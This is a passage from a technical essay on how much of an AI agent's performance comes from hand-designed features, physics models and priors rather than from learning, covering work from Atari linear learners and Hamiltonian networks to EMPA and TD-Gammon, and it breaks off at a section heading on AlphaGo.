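The reply refutes the claim that perception can't be separated even in principle. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) describes the 1992 position more mildly, as a proposal to add representation-building and parallel interaction to the usual stages of analogy. Forbus and colleagues could accept most of that proposal. The point about credit still holds, though, and applies to both sides. PHINEAS was given the brick's behaviour in a qualitative vocabulary that people had designed, and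 it searched its memory with an index made for physical behaviour. Forbus and colleagues themselves write that the results of a comparison "depend crucially on the representations used". Neither side measured how much of the result came from the representation.

### Very weak learners with good features

One way to measure how much of a task hand-written perception solves is to make the learner so weak that it can't contribute much. Three sets of experiments from 2015 to 2018 did roughly that. Their scores are old, but their designs are still useful.

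Liang and colleagues kept their linear learner the same and changed its features. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the best earlier features of this generic kind had given an average of −19.2. Features that recorded the relative positions of colours raised it to 4.9 with the same amount of practice. They then trained for 200 million frames and added more to the features:

| Features | Pong | Q*bert | Asterix |
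|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions of colours | 10.9 | 3,648 | 8,194 |
| The same, plus movement | 18.9 | 3,609 | 8,929 |
| The same, with colour patches as objects | 20.1 | 6,947 | 4,401 |

Better features nearly doubled the score in Q*bert. In Asterix the detector lowered the score, perhaps because it merged separate objects. The last feature set defines about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur, so the learner is weak only in form. It was also unreliable, and in the driving game Up 'n Down many of the 24 trials improved steadily, then collapsed and never recovered.

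Cuccu and colleagues used a very simple method to learn their features instead of writing them by hand. Their dictionary of image fragments starts empty. The program subtracts the fragments it already has from a new screen, and if enough of the picture is left over, the remainder becomes a new fragment. The policy receives a list of ones and zeros that records which fragments appear on the screen. The policy has one neuron per joystick action, and an evolutionary method adjusts its weights between games.

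The small networks had mixed results. Cuccu and colleagues compared their agent's scores in ten games with published scores from other evolutionary methods that used much larger networks. Their agent had the best score in two games, with 4,600 in Phoenix against 4,041 for the runner-up, and the worst in five, including Demon Attack, with 325 against 3,590 for the best. Training used very little computation, with games lasting at most 1,000 frames and a whole run taking two to three hours on one machine. In Q*bert, which is fairly demanding, the agent scored 1,250 with six neurons, and the best of the larger networks scored 1,350 with about 650. A good decision rule can therefore be very small in some games, but the experiment doesn't establish this for Atari in general.

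Simulated robots are the clearest case. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies for the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body learns to walk, hop or swim. The simulator supplies the state of the body, mainly joint angles and velocities, so the agent needs no vision. Their policy is a = Mx, where x is the list of state values, M is a table of weights and a is the list of forces on the joints.

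They found M by random search. The program picks a random change δ to the weights, runs one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and compares the total rewards r₊ and r₋. After doing this for N random changes, it updates the weights:

M ← M + (α / (N·s)) · Σ (r₊ − r₋) · δ

Here α sets the step size and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Changes that helped pull the weights toward them, and changes that hurt push the weights away. The best of their four versions compares as follows with published results for a neural network trained by TRPO, a standard method at the time:

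| Task | Target score | Episodes, random search | Episodes, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | Did not reach it |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 73,500 |

On Humanoid, the most complicated body, the linear policies of Mania and colleagues reached average rewards above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. These results came after tuning and were averaged over three runs. When they repeated each task 100 times, about 70% of the runs succeeded, but only 20% on Walker2d. Better learners also had an advantage on some tasks. After ten million steps of HalfCheetah, random search had reached 5,024, and a newer method called Soft Actor-Critic had reached about 11,500.

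*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives one reason why such a crude search can work. In the task it analyses, an agent that explores by trying random actions searches a space of 6,000 dimensions, because every action in the episode can vary. An agent that varies the weights of its policy searches only 17 dimensions. The policy needs so few weights because the state values are so informative.

The designers helped in other ways too. In Humanoid, the agent earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Random search kept finding policies that stood still, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. They also had to rescale each state value using its running average and spread before any linear policy could learn Humanoid.

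### Two checks

The experiments suggest one check for an agent with hand-written features, which is to keep the features and replace the learner with something as simple as possible, such as a fixed rule, a weighted sum or random search. If the score stays about the same, the learning algorithm contributed little to it. Gulrez and Mansell's Breakout program is the extreme case, since it involves no learning.

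The other check is to keep the learner and replace the features with raw input. Delfosse and colleagues compared the two kinds of input in eight Atari games. They used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, to train agents on the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. These agents, which had a network with two layers of 64 units and trained for 20 million frames, scored at least as well as PPO agents that learned from pixels. Where the two scores are close, the object list meant that the agent didn't have to learn to detect objects, but an agent could reach a similar score without a hand-written list.

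Together, the checks separate four cases:

| | Raw input works too | Raw input fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest learner works | The task is easy either way | The features solved most of the task |
| Simplest learner fails | The learning algorithm did most of the work | The agent needed both |

Both checks have flaws. Whether an agent fails on raw input depends on how long it may practise, so it is better to compare whole learning curves than final scores. Agents that learn from pixels usually need a different network too, so the check changes both the input and the network. A weak learner can also fail just because a feature has an inconvenient form. For example, a wheel's angle in degrees jumps from 359 to 0 when the wheel passes the top. A weighted sum can't handle that jump, but it may work well if the designer supplies the angle's sine and cosine instead.

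The checks also miss help that the designer gives outside the features, such as removing Humanoid's bonus. Agents that learn from pixels get plenty of this kind of help.

### Designers' choices in learned perception

DQN's designers chose convolution, stacked frames and repeated actions, and in the 2013 version they also cropped the image to roughly the playing area. They clipped rewards too, so that any gain counted as 1 and any loss as −1. This let them use the same training settings in games with very different scoring, but it changed the agent's goal. In Space Invaders, for example, a command ship worth 200 points counted the same as an invader worth 5.

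Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much such choices matter. They built an agent that learned four things its designers would normally fix, then put the usual fixed choices back one at a time. The comparison covered 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game:

| Usual choice | Learned replacement | Result on Atari |
|---|---|---|
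| Repeat every action four times | The agent chooses how long to repeat | Fixed choice slightly better |
| A tuned discount for later rewards | The agent adjusts the discount as it learns | Learned version slightly better |
| Clip rewards | Rescale by the running average and spread of returns | Clipping clearly better |
| Small grey images, four frames stacked | Full-size colour images and a network with memory | Learned version better |

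The last row is about perception. The network with memory handled Atari's flickering objects without the special processing that DQN's designers had added. Reward clipping was the only fixed choice with a clear advantage. Hessel and colleagues suspect this is because counting rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games. But in a few, such as Centipede, clipping left the agent stuck with a poor policy.

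The researchers then moved two agents, one with all the learned parts and one with all the usual choices, to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning either. On average, the learned version did much better than the other and also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks. This is good evidence that choices made for Atari can hurt elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about vision, because the agents receive a list of numbers instead of an image. It also provides little evidence about the harm from clipping rewards, which already lie between 0 and 1 in these tasks, so the difference must come mainly from the other parts.

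The learned version also depended on designers' choices. Hessel and colleagues chose the filter sizes, the type of memory, the maximum number of repeats and how fast the discount adapts. These choices are more general than the ones they replaced, so one setting can work for more tasks.

### Learned objects and pretrained features

Object discovery methods are designed to produce a list of objects like OCAtari's without anyone specifying colours or labelling objects. Many give a network a limited number of slots, each with room for one object, and train it to rebuild the image from the slots. Splitting the scene into objects is then an efficient way to describe it. The designer still chooses the number of slots and how much each can hold.

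Atari's tiny objects were hard for these methods to detect. Delfosse and colleagues compared two such methods, SPACE (2020) and SPOC (2022), with their own memory reader on seven games. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of actual objects found. SPACE averaged 31.5%, SPOC 77.3% and the memory reader 93.9%. SPOC was slightly ahead in Ms. Pac-Man but scored only 40.2% in Tennis. Object size explains much of the difficulty. The ball matters more to the player than anything else on the screen, but a ball of 2 × 4 pixels takes up only 8 of the 33,600 pixels, so a network can leave it out and still get 99.98% of the picture right.

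By 2025 researchers often started from large vision networks already trained on other images. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and an agent can use its outputs as features with no further training. SAM 3, which Meta released that November, outlines and tracks every object in a video that matches a short phrase. It does the work of the first four steps of the hand-written detector, with the phrase in place of the colour threshold. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argued in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that general segmentation models already separate objects better than slot methods do, and that researchers should now study what object lists are useful for.

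Some agents still use small, specialised perception. AXIOM, a game-playing agent from 2025, explains each pixel with a compact object model that its designers specified, and language models can now write colour detectors. Either approach can suit the images of a simple game better than a large network. DINOv3, for example, is a large network that divides an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. A Breakout ball fills about 3% of one square, so a designer would probably have to enlarge the image first.

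Pretrained features also complicate the raw-input check. An agent that uses them may need few environment steps, but that count leaves out the 1.7 billion images used in pretraining. Comparing it with an agent that learns to see from scratch shows how much the pretraining helps, but a test of the learning algorithm has to give both agents the same features.

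## Hand-written physics and learned physics

The same question of credit applies to the dynamics model, f, which many agents use to predict the results of their actions. A designer can fix part of f and let the agent learn the rest, so f is rarely entirely hand-written or entirely learned.

### Planning by rollout

An agent with a dynamics model can try out actions without taking them. The standard method, which engineers call model predictive control, is a loop:

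1. Propose a number of action sequences, each H steps long.
2. Starting from the current representation, apply x′ = f(x, a) once for each action in a sequence. The chain of predicted situations is a *rollout*.
3. Score each rollout, usually by adding up the rewards it predicts.
4. Take the first action of the best sequence and throw the rest away.
5. Observe what happens and start again.

Suppose the ball in Breakout is 9 rows above the paddle at column 70, moving three rows down and two columns right per frame. The paddle is also at column 70, and in each frame it can stay or move three columns either way. The ball will reach the paddle's row in three frames, at column 76. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 action sequences of that length, and the agent can score each by how far the paddle ends up from the ball. Staying put misses by six columns, and moving right every time overshoots by three. Two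 moves to the right and one pause, in any order, put the paddle at column 76, under the ball.

A horizon of 20 frames gives about 3.5 billion action sequences, so most planners try only a sample. One common approach draws a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best tenth, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats. Board-game programs usually grow a tree of promising moves instead.

Planning again at every step limits the damage from a bad forecast, but errors still build up inside each rollout. If every prediction is off by up to ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L per step, the error after H steps can reach

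ε · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

If a learned model adds an error of at most ε = 0.01 at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L = 1.1, the total error can reach 0.16 after 10 steps and 0.57 after 20. The planner makes this worse because it picks the sequence with the highest predicted score, which tends to be one that the model overestimates.

People seem to manage with short rollouts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* covers 121 strategic games that its participants had never played. A model that runs a few quick, shallow simulations was better at predicting how novices judged and played these games than models with more or less computing power. But the novices knew the rules, so they did not have to learn the dynamics.

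### Four sources of a dynamics model

Agents differ in how much of f a person has already filled in. For a ball thrown through the air, the options look like this:

| Source | For a thrown ball | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | A program with gravity, air resistance and the ball's weight filled in | Nothing |
| Equations with fitted constants | v′ = v + (g − c·v)·Δt, for the vertical speed v | The two constants g and c |
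| Network constrained by physical law | A network outputs the ball's energy, and fixed equations turn that into motion | The energy function |
| Unconstrained network | A network maps position and speed to the next position and speed | Everything |

One controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, plans in a copy of the simulator that runs the task, so its forecasts are exact and its score depends only on how well it searches. This makes planning look easier than it would be in a warehouse or on a street, which nobody can simulate exactly. However, a person no longer has to write the simulator. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes language models that write an unfamiliar game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it.

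Fitting constants takes very little data. The equation in the table is a weighted sum of two features, so by the σ²k/n rule about 200 noisy observations are enough to reduce the excess error to 0.01σ². But if the wind blows, no values of g and c will be right, and more data won't help.

A single equation also fails when the ball bounces. A *switching linear dynamical system* keeps several simple rules of motion, such as one for free flight and one for a bounce, and learns when each applies. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) proposes such systems as standard parts for dynamics models, and AXIOM's motion model is one. The designer still fixes most of the structure. Ten variables can influence one another in more than a trillion patterns, so Da Costa and colleagues search over only four settings that control the model's depth. They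 say that learning structure and constants together at scale is still unsolved. In the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people had hard-coded the structure.

An unconstrained network has the fewest built-in assumptions and needs the most data. It doesn't have to predict the next observation. For example, MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, plans with a learned model trained to predict only rewards, values and moves.

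### Which part of the physics helps

Networks constrained by physical law often predict much better than unconstrained ones. But they usually contain several assumptions at once, so the improvement may not come from the physical law.

The best-known example is the Hamiltonian neural network, which Samuel Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a system's total energy H depends on its positions q and momenta p (momentum is mass times velocity), and two equations turn the energy into motion:

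dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H = p²/2m + kq²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p/m, which is just the velocity, and dp/dt = −kq, the pull of the spring. A Hamiltonian network learns H from data and leaves the two equations fixed. Its energy can't change over time, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Researchers commonly credited this property with the better predictions. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, checked this by examining the parts of the design separately. They compared Hamiltonian neural networks with a neural ODE, a network that outputs the state's rate of change directly and has no physics built in. The test systems were pendulums with several links, joined either rigidly or by springs. Each prediction ran 20 times longer than the training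 sequences.

Energy conservation was not the explanation. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy function, which may differ from the true one. Training fits only the slopes of the learned function, and small errors in slope add up as the system moves away from its starting point. Among models with equal prediction error, Hamiltonian networks violated conservation of the true energy about as much as neural ODEs did, and the violation grew steadily with time in both.

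Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, meaning that a patch of possible starting states keeps the same area as it moves. Gruver and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the neural ODE toward this property. The penalty brought no real benefit, and in some cases the networks that came closest to being symplectic made worse predictions.

What did help was much simpler. In many Hamiltonian networks the designer splits the energy into a part due to motion and a part due to position. This split forces positions to change only through velocities, and forces to act only on velocities:

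dq/dt = v and dv/dt = A(q, v).

The network then only has to learn the acceleration A. When Gruver and colleagues gave the neural ODE this second-order structure, it performed nearly as well as the Hamiltonian network on many systems. Hamiltonian networks without the structure did significantly worse than those with it.

A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles. In those coordinates, the energy has a short formula and the acceleration has a long one, so the energy is easier to learn. For spring pendulums described by x and y coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the gap disappeared or reversed. Some of the benefit credited to physics therefore came from the choice of coordinates.

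Building in energy conservation can also make a model worse. Friction reduces a system's energy, and a plain Hamiltonian network fitted data with friction poorly. Other researchers had extended the Hamiltonian design with a term for outside forces, and the neural ODE with second-order structure matched that version with a fraction of its parameters and computation. Robots lose energy to friction and gain it from their motors, so the weaker assumption of second-order structure is usually safer for them. A designer makes the same assumption by giving an agent the ball's speed along with its position.

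### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network with no built-in physics may predict motion very well without having learned the physics. Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 billion tokens of simulated data to continue a planet's path from its earlier positions. Its predictions were highly accurate.

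Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, but he had no theory of gravity. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to falling apples and tides. To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the trained network a small amount of data from a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A network whose predictions were based on Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

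Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces the transformer predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead returned a nonsensical formula that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This matters in practice because models that did better on such probes also did better when the researchers retrained them for new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

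One could conclude that networks need the laws of mechanics built in. A 2026 follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that three much smaller changes are enough:

| Change | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Predict coordinates as continuous numbers, not as entries in a vocabulary | Nearby positions behave alike |
| Add noise to the past positions during training | The model's own small errors will feed into later predictions |
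| Let the network see only the most recent positions | The future depends on the present state, not on a long history |

With the first two changes, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Quantities resembling Newton's forces appeared inside it only when the researchers also shortened the history.

A little algebra shows why the short history matters. For small time steps Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

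x_{t+1} = 2x_t − x_{t−1} + a(x_t)·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are therefore enough, but only for a network that computes a, which amounts to computing the force. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit has an alternative. It can work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it, without representing force at all.

This is close to the assumption that Gruver and colleagues found most useful, since both reduce motion to a current state and an acceleration. It is weaker than Newton's law and applies to far more systems, though not all. If an unseen planet were pulling on the visible one, the network could not detect it from two positions, so situations with different futures would look identical. A longer history could help in that case.

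### What infants seem to know

The broader argument for building physics into agents draws on studies of babies. In a 1991 experiment by Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos, infants watched a carrot slide behind a screen that had a window in its upper half. A short carrot passed below the window, out of sight. A tall carrot should have appeared in the window, but the experimenters kept it from appearing. Infants of three and a half months looked longer at the tall carrot, which suggests that they expected a hidden object to keep existing and stay the same height.

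Elizabeth Spelke and others concluded from many such results that humans start life with *core knowledge*, a few basic systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space. Infants expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths, and to affect each other only on contact. The infants' age doesn't settle whether this knowledge is innate, because a baby has been awake for hundreds of hours by three and a half months. Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence on that question. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that chicks with no experience of hidden objects look for a missing object behind a screen big enough to hide it.

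Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman applied this research to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of practice, DQN scored less than a tenth of what a professional tester scored after two hours. Later variants of DQN came close to the tester's score, but they also practised for 924 hours. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn faster because they bring intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and causal models to the game. They left open whether evolution or early experience supplies these.

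They also pointed out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately take on a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. An agent that plans by rollout can too, because only the scoring in step 3 has to change. DQN would have to train again, because its estimates are tied to one reward.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied in a commentary, *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted most of the list of ingredients but put more weight on autonomy, meaning that agents should acquire their own models and learn how to use them with as little detailed human engineering as possible. A model hand-designed for one domain works only as far as its designer understood that domain.

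Both sides want agents that have a model, so they disagree mostly about who should supply it and how specific it should be. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, still takes the structured side and argues for combining language models with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of thought.

### A game player with a built-in language of rules

The strongest example on that side is EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built it to learn new video games as quickly as people do, and describe it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). The Gershman Lab lists the paper as in press at *Philosophical Transactions A*.

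EMPA receives a list of objects with their classes and locations, and a record of the interactions between them, rather than pixels. From these it infers a *theory* of the game, which is a short program with three parts: how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch, and the conditions for winning and losing. In a typical game, the theory might be that touching a key picks it up, that a door blocks anyone without a key, and that the player wins when no doors are left.

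Bayes' rule scores each theory θ by how well it explains the states s seen so far, given the actions a:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ).

Suppose a yellow square moves one step to the right three times in a row. If yellow squares are missiles that fly right at speed 1, the probability of this is 1. If they wander at random, with equal chances of staying put or moving in any of four directions, the probability is (1/5)³, or 1/125. Because the prior p(θ) is the same for every theory, the missile theory is now 125 times as probable as the wandering theory.

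EMPA then plans by simulating action sequences in the most probable theory, giving extra credit to those that reach subgoals or get closer to them. It also makes some plans only to touch a kind of object it has not touched before, because it has the most to learn from those objects.

For the comparison with people, 300 participants played games from a set of 90, with 20 people on each game. All objects were plain coloured blocks, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

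κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps gets 0.005, about 1,600 times the 0.0000032 that a player gets for winning two of the five in 250,000 steps.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for two levels and never won the others. People were at a disadvantage because their games ran in real time, while the programs' games waited for each action.

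These results are impressive, but the test games suit EMPA very well. EMPA writes its theories in a subset of VGDL, the Video Game Description Language. Of the 27 base games, 17 came from a competition whose games are all written in VGDL, and Tsividis and colleagues designed the other 10 in a similar style. The remaining games are variants of these 27. EMPA considers 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting and picking up, and it assumes that a game ends when the number of some object reaches zero. The researchers used only games that end this way.

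With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. Singling one out takes only about 125 bits of information, or 125 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. Each contact rule applies to one pair of classes, so each collision determines a small part of the theory independently of the rest. A network that starts without these categories has to find them before it can learn as quickly.

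Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge the match and say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well elsewhere. They also say they don't intend Double DQN as a serious rival, since it wasn't designed to learn in a few minutes. The comparison shows that the right prior could improve efficiency a thousandfold, but it doesn't show that an agent could manage without a designer who knows the language of the games. VERSES likewise tests its agent, AXIOM, on games whose published regularities are the ones AXIOM assumes. A fairer test would use games whose structure the agent's designers had not seen, and *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines* (2025) proposes a benchmark of this kind, with a constant supply of games built on new rules.

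EMPA's advantage also depends on how it explores and plans, because a language for writing rules is of little use to an agent that never reaches the objects it needs to learn about. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, or removed several of its planning aids, EMPA failed about as often as Double DQN, even though it still had the same language for its theories.

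A retest in May 2026 added a competitor that did not exist when Tsividis and colleagues ran their experiments. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, gave twelve VGDL games to people, EMPA, two deep reinforcement learning agents and eight language models trained to reason before answering. The language models received the colour and position of each object as text, and their weights did not change during play. The share of levels solved was as follows:

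| Player | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best language model | 65% |
| EMPA | 64% |
| Double DQN | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest language model | 11% |

Botos and colleagues also compared how many steps programs and people needed to win a level for the first time. They measured the distance between each program's distribution of step counts and the human one, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match. EMPA scored 0.49 and Double DQN 3.07. Seven of the eight language models came closer to the human distribution than EMPA did, the best at 0.28. EMPA was better than the language models at using what it had learned. After the first win, people took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, EMPA took 34, and the language models took 45 to 88. Some language models replayed their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one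 in their reasoning.

So a general-purpose model can now match EMPA without being given the list of interactions, but it still starts with prior knowledge. The prompt for these results described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. The models were also trained on a great deal of human writing, including text about keys, doors and monsters. The results support the view of Botvinick's group that designers don't have to build in the knowledge themselves, and the view of Lake's group that fast learning requires prior knowledge.

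### Questions about colliding objects

EMPA's advantage came from assumptions that matched its games. Results on a test called CLEVRER show how a general network can overtake a system built for the task. Kexin Yi and colleagues released the test in 2020 with 20,000 short simulated videos of blocks, balls and cylinders that slide and collide. The questions ask what happened, why it happened, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a particular object. A system gets a multiple-choice question right only if it judges every option correctly.

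Yi and colleagues also built a system for the task, NS-DR. One module finds the objects, another turns the question into a small program, a third predicts motion, and hand-written code runs the program on the results. In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), Ding and colleagues replaced nearly all of this with a single transformer, Aloe. It receives the words of the question and object descriptions from a network that learned without labels to split images into objects. During training, it also fills in object descriptions that the researchers have hidden.

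| | What happened | Why | What next | What if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| Aloe | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Aloe without self-attention | 45.4% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 9.9% |

Aloe's lead is largest on the "what if" questions, where one would expect an explicit model of motion to help most. The network's design still matters, because the last row shows that scores fall sharply without self-attention, which lets the network compare every object at every moment with every other.

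NS-DR's motion predictor was itself a learned network, although this result is sometimes described as a defeat for built-in physics. People had instead specified how the work was divided between the modules, so an error in one module passed to the next with no chance of correction. Later in 2021, Mingyu Ding and colleagues gave a system actual equations of motion and fitted each object's mass, speed and bounciness to the video. It answered about 84% of the "what if" questions correctly, which beat Aloe, although Aloe stayed ahead on explanation. The equations had an advantage similar to EMPA's, since the CLEVRER videos came from a physics simulator.

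### Physics from video

Unlike simulated video, real video doesn't come from known equations, and there is far more of it. If a network can learn from ordinary footage that objects persist and don't pass through each other, the designer doesn't have to write these rules by hand. Garrido and colleagues tested this idea in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) with V-JEPA, a model from Meta. V-JEPA trains by predicting learned features of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels, so it doesn't have to predict details like every leaf and ripple.

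The test uses the same method as the infant studies. The researchers show the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen. They measure surprise as the gap between the features V-JEPA predicts and the features of what appears, and the model is right if this gap is larger for the impossible video. Guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA got 98% on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Models that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, scored closer to chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of unique video still scored above chance.

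Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can develop some intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. The IntPhys result supports this, but the scores on the other two tests are far too low to count as understanding. Meta's IntPhys 2, also from 2025, is a harder test with more complex scenes. Most models performed at chance on it, while people were almost perfect.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tests whether the kind of video is the problem, since babies don't learn from internet clips. Training a V-JEPA model on footage from cameras worn by three young children did not significantly improve its score on IntPhys 2. The amount of footage was very small by the standards of video models, so this is weak evidence against learning from video in general. It does suggest that a child's view is not enough for current architectures, and that babies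 may depend on touching and moving things, innate knowledge, or both.

For an agent, passing such tests matters less than whether the model is good enough to plan with. V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It then trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to predict the effects of actions. To move a cup, the robot receives a picture of the goal and runs the loop described at the start of this section. It samples action sequences, predicts the features each would lead to, and takes the first action of the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal. Planning took about 16 seconds per action. In laboratories absent from the training data, the robot successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

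The world models of 2026 have gone in two directions. Google's Genie 3, which the company opened to some paying users in January, generates a scene from a text description and redraws it in real time as the user moves around, without a physics engine. LeWorldModel, from a group that includes Yann LeCun, is much smaller. It has about 15 million parameters and learns from pixels in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Its developers report that it plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained networks, and that physically impossible events register as surprising. However, they trained it on recordings of specific control tasks, so it has learned only the physics of those tasks.

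## Board-game programs with the human knowledge removed step by step

Board games come close to a controlled test of hand-written parts, because the rules stay the same while programmers change what they build in. Between 1989 and 2019, researchers removed expert features, records of human games and finally the rules that a program used for planning. Networks and hardware improved over the same period, so the programs differ in other ways too. (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.)

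| Program | Human games | Expert features | Rules for planning | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Given | Strong intermediate player | Recorded expert games |
| TD-Gammon, raw board | No | No | Given | About equal to Neurogammon | 200,000 games |
| TD-Gammon 1.0, 1991 | No | Yes | Given | Not far below the best humans | Self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Given | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Several months |
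| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | No | No | Given | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 3 days, 4.9 million games |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | No | No | Given | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | 34 hours, 5,000 TPUs |
| MuZero, 2019 | No | No | Learned | Matched AlphaZero | About 1,000 newer TPUs |

### Backgammon with and without expert features

Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around the board, and they can hit an opposing checker that stands alone, which sends it back. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares two neural networks that learned the game. One of them, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers at each location, plus hand-written features such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit.

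TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. It estimates the outcome Y of each position, and after every move it changes its weights w by

Δw = α · (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y_k,

where the sum runs over the positions k = 1 to t. If the estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 50% after a move, the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position. The number α sets the size of the correction, and λ sets how strongly it reaches back to positions before that. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y_{t+1}.

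The first version of TD-Gammon received only the raw board and a list of legal moves. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 games of practice, it played about as well as Neurogammon, so self-play had made up for the lack of expert games and features. Some of the network's weights formed patterns resembling features an engineer might have written. In an earlier paper, Tesauro reported that self-taught networks beat comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data.

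When Tesauro added the expert features to the raw board input, the self-taught network clearly surpassed Neurogammon and every other backgammon program. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost to three top players by about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40 games, but it had also trained for longer and searched further ahead.

Expert knowledge can also be wrong, and a programmer who copies it into an evaluation function copies the mistakes too. For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts played certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to the 5 point, a risky spot. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. Some top players tried it, and it soon became the standard choice.

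For years nobody could repeat this success in other games. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, who built the chess program KnightCap, mention disappointing attempts at Othello, Go and chess. Tesauro suggests that the dice helped by pushing the program into varied positions, helping to bring even random games to an end, and making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In a game without dice, the designer has to supply the variety, and AlphaZero's designers later did so by adding random noise to its choice of moves.

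### From AlphaGo to MuZero

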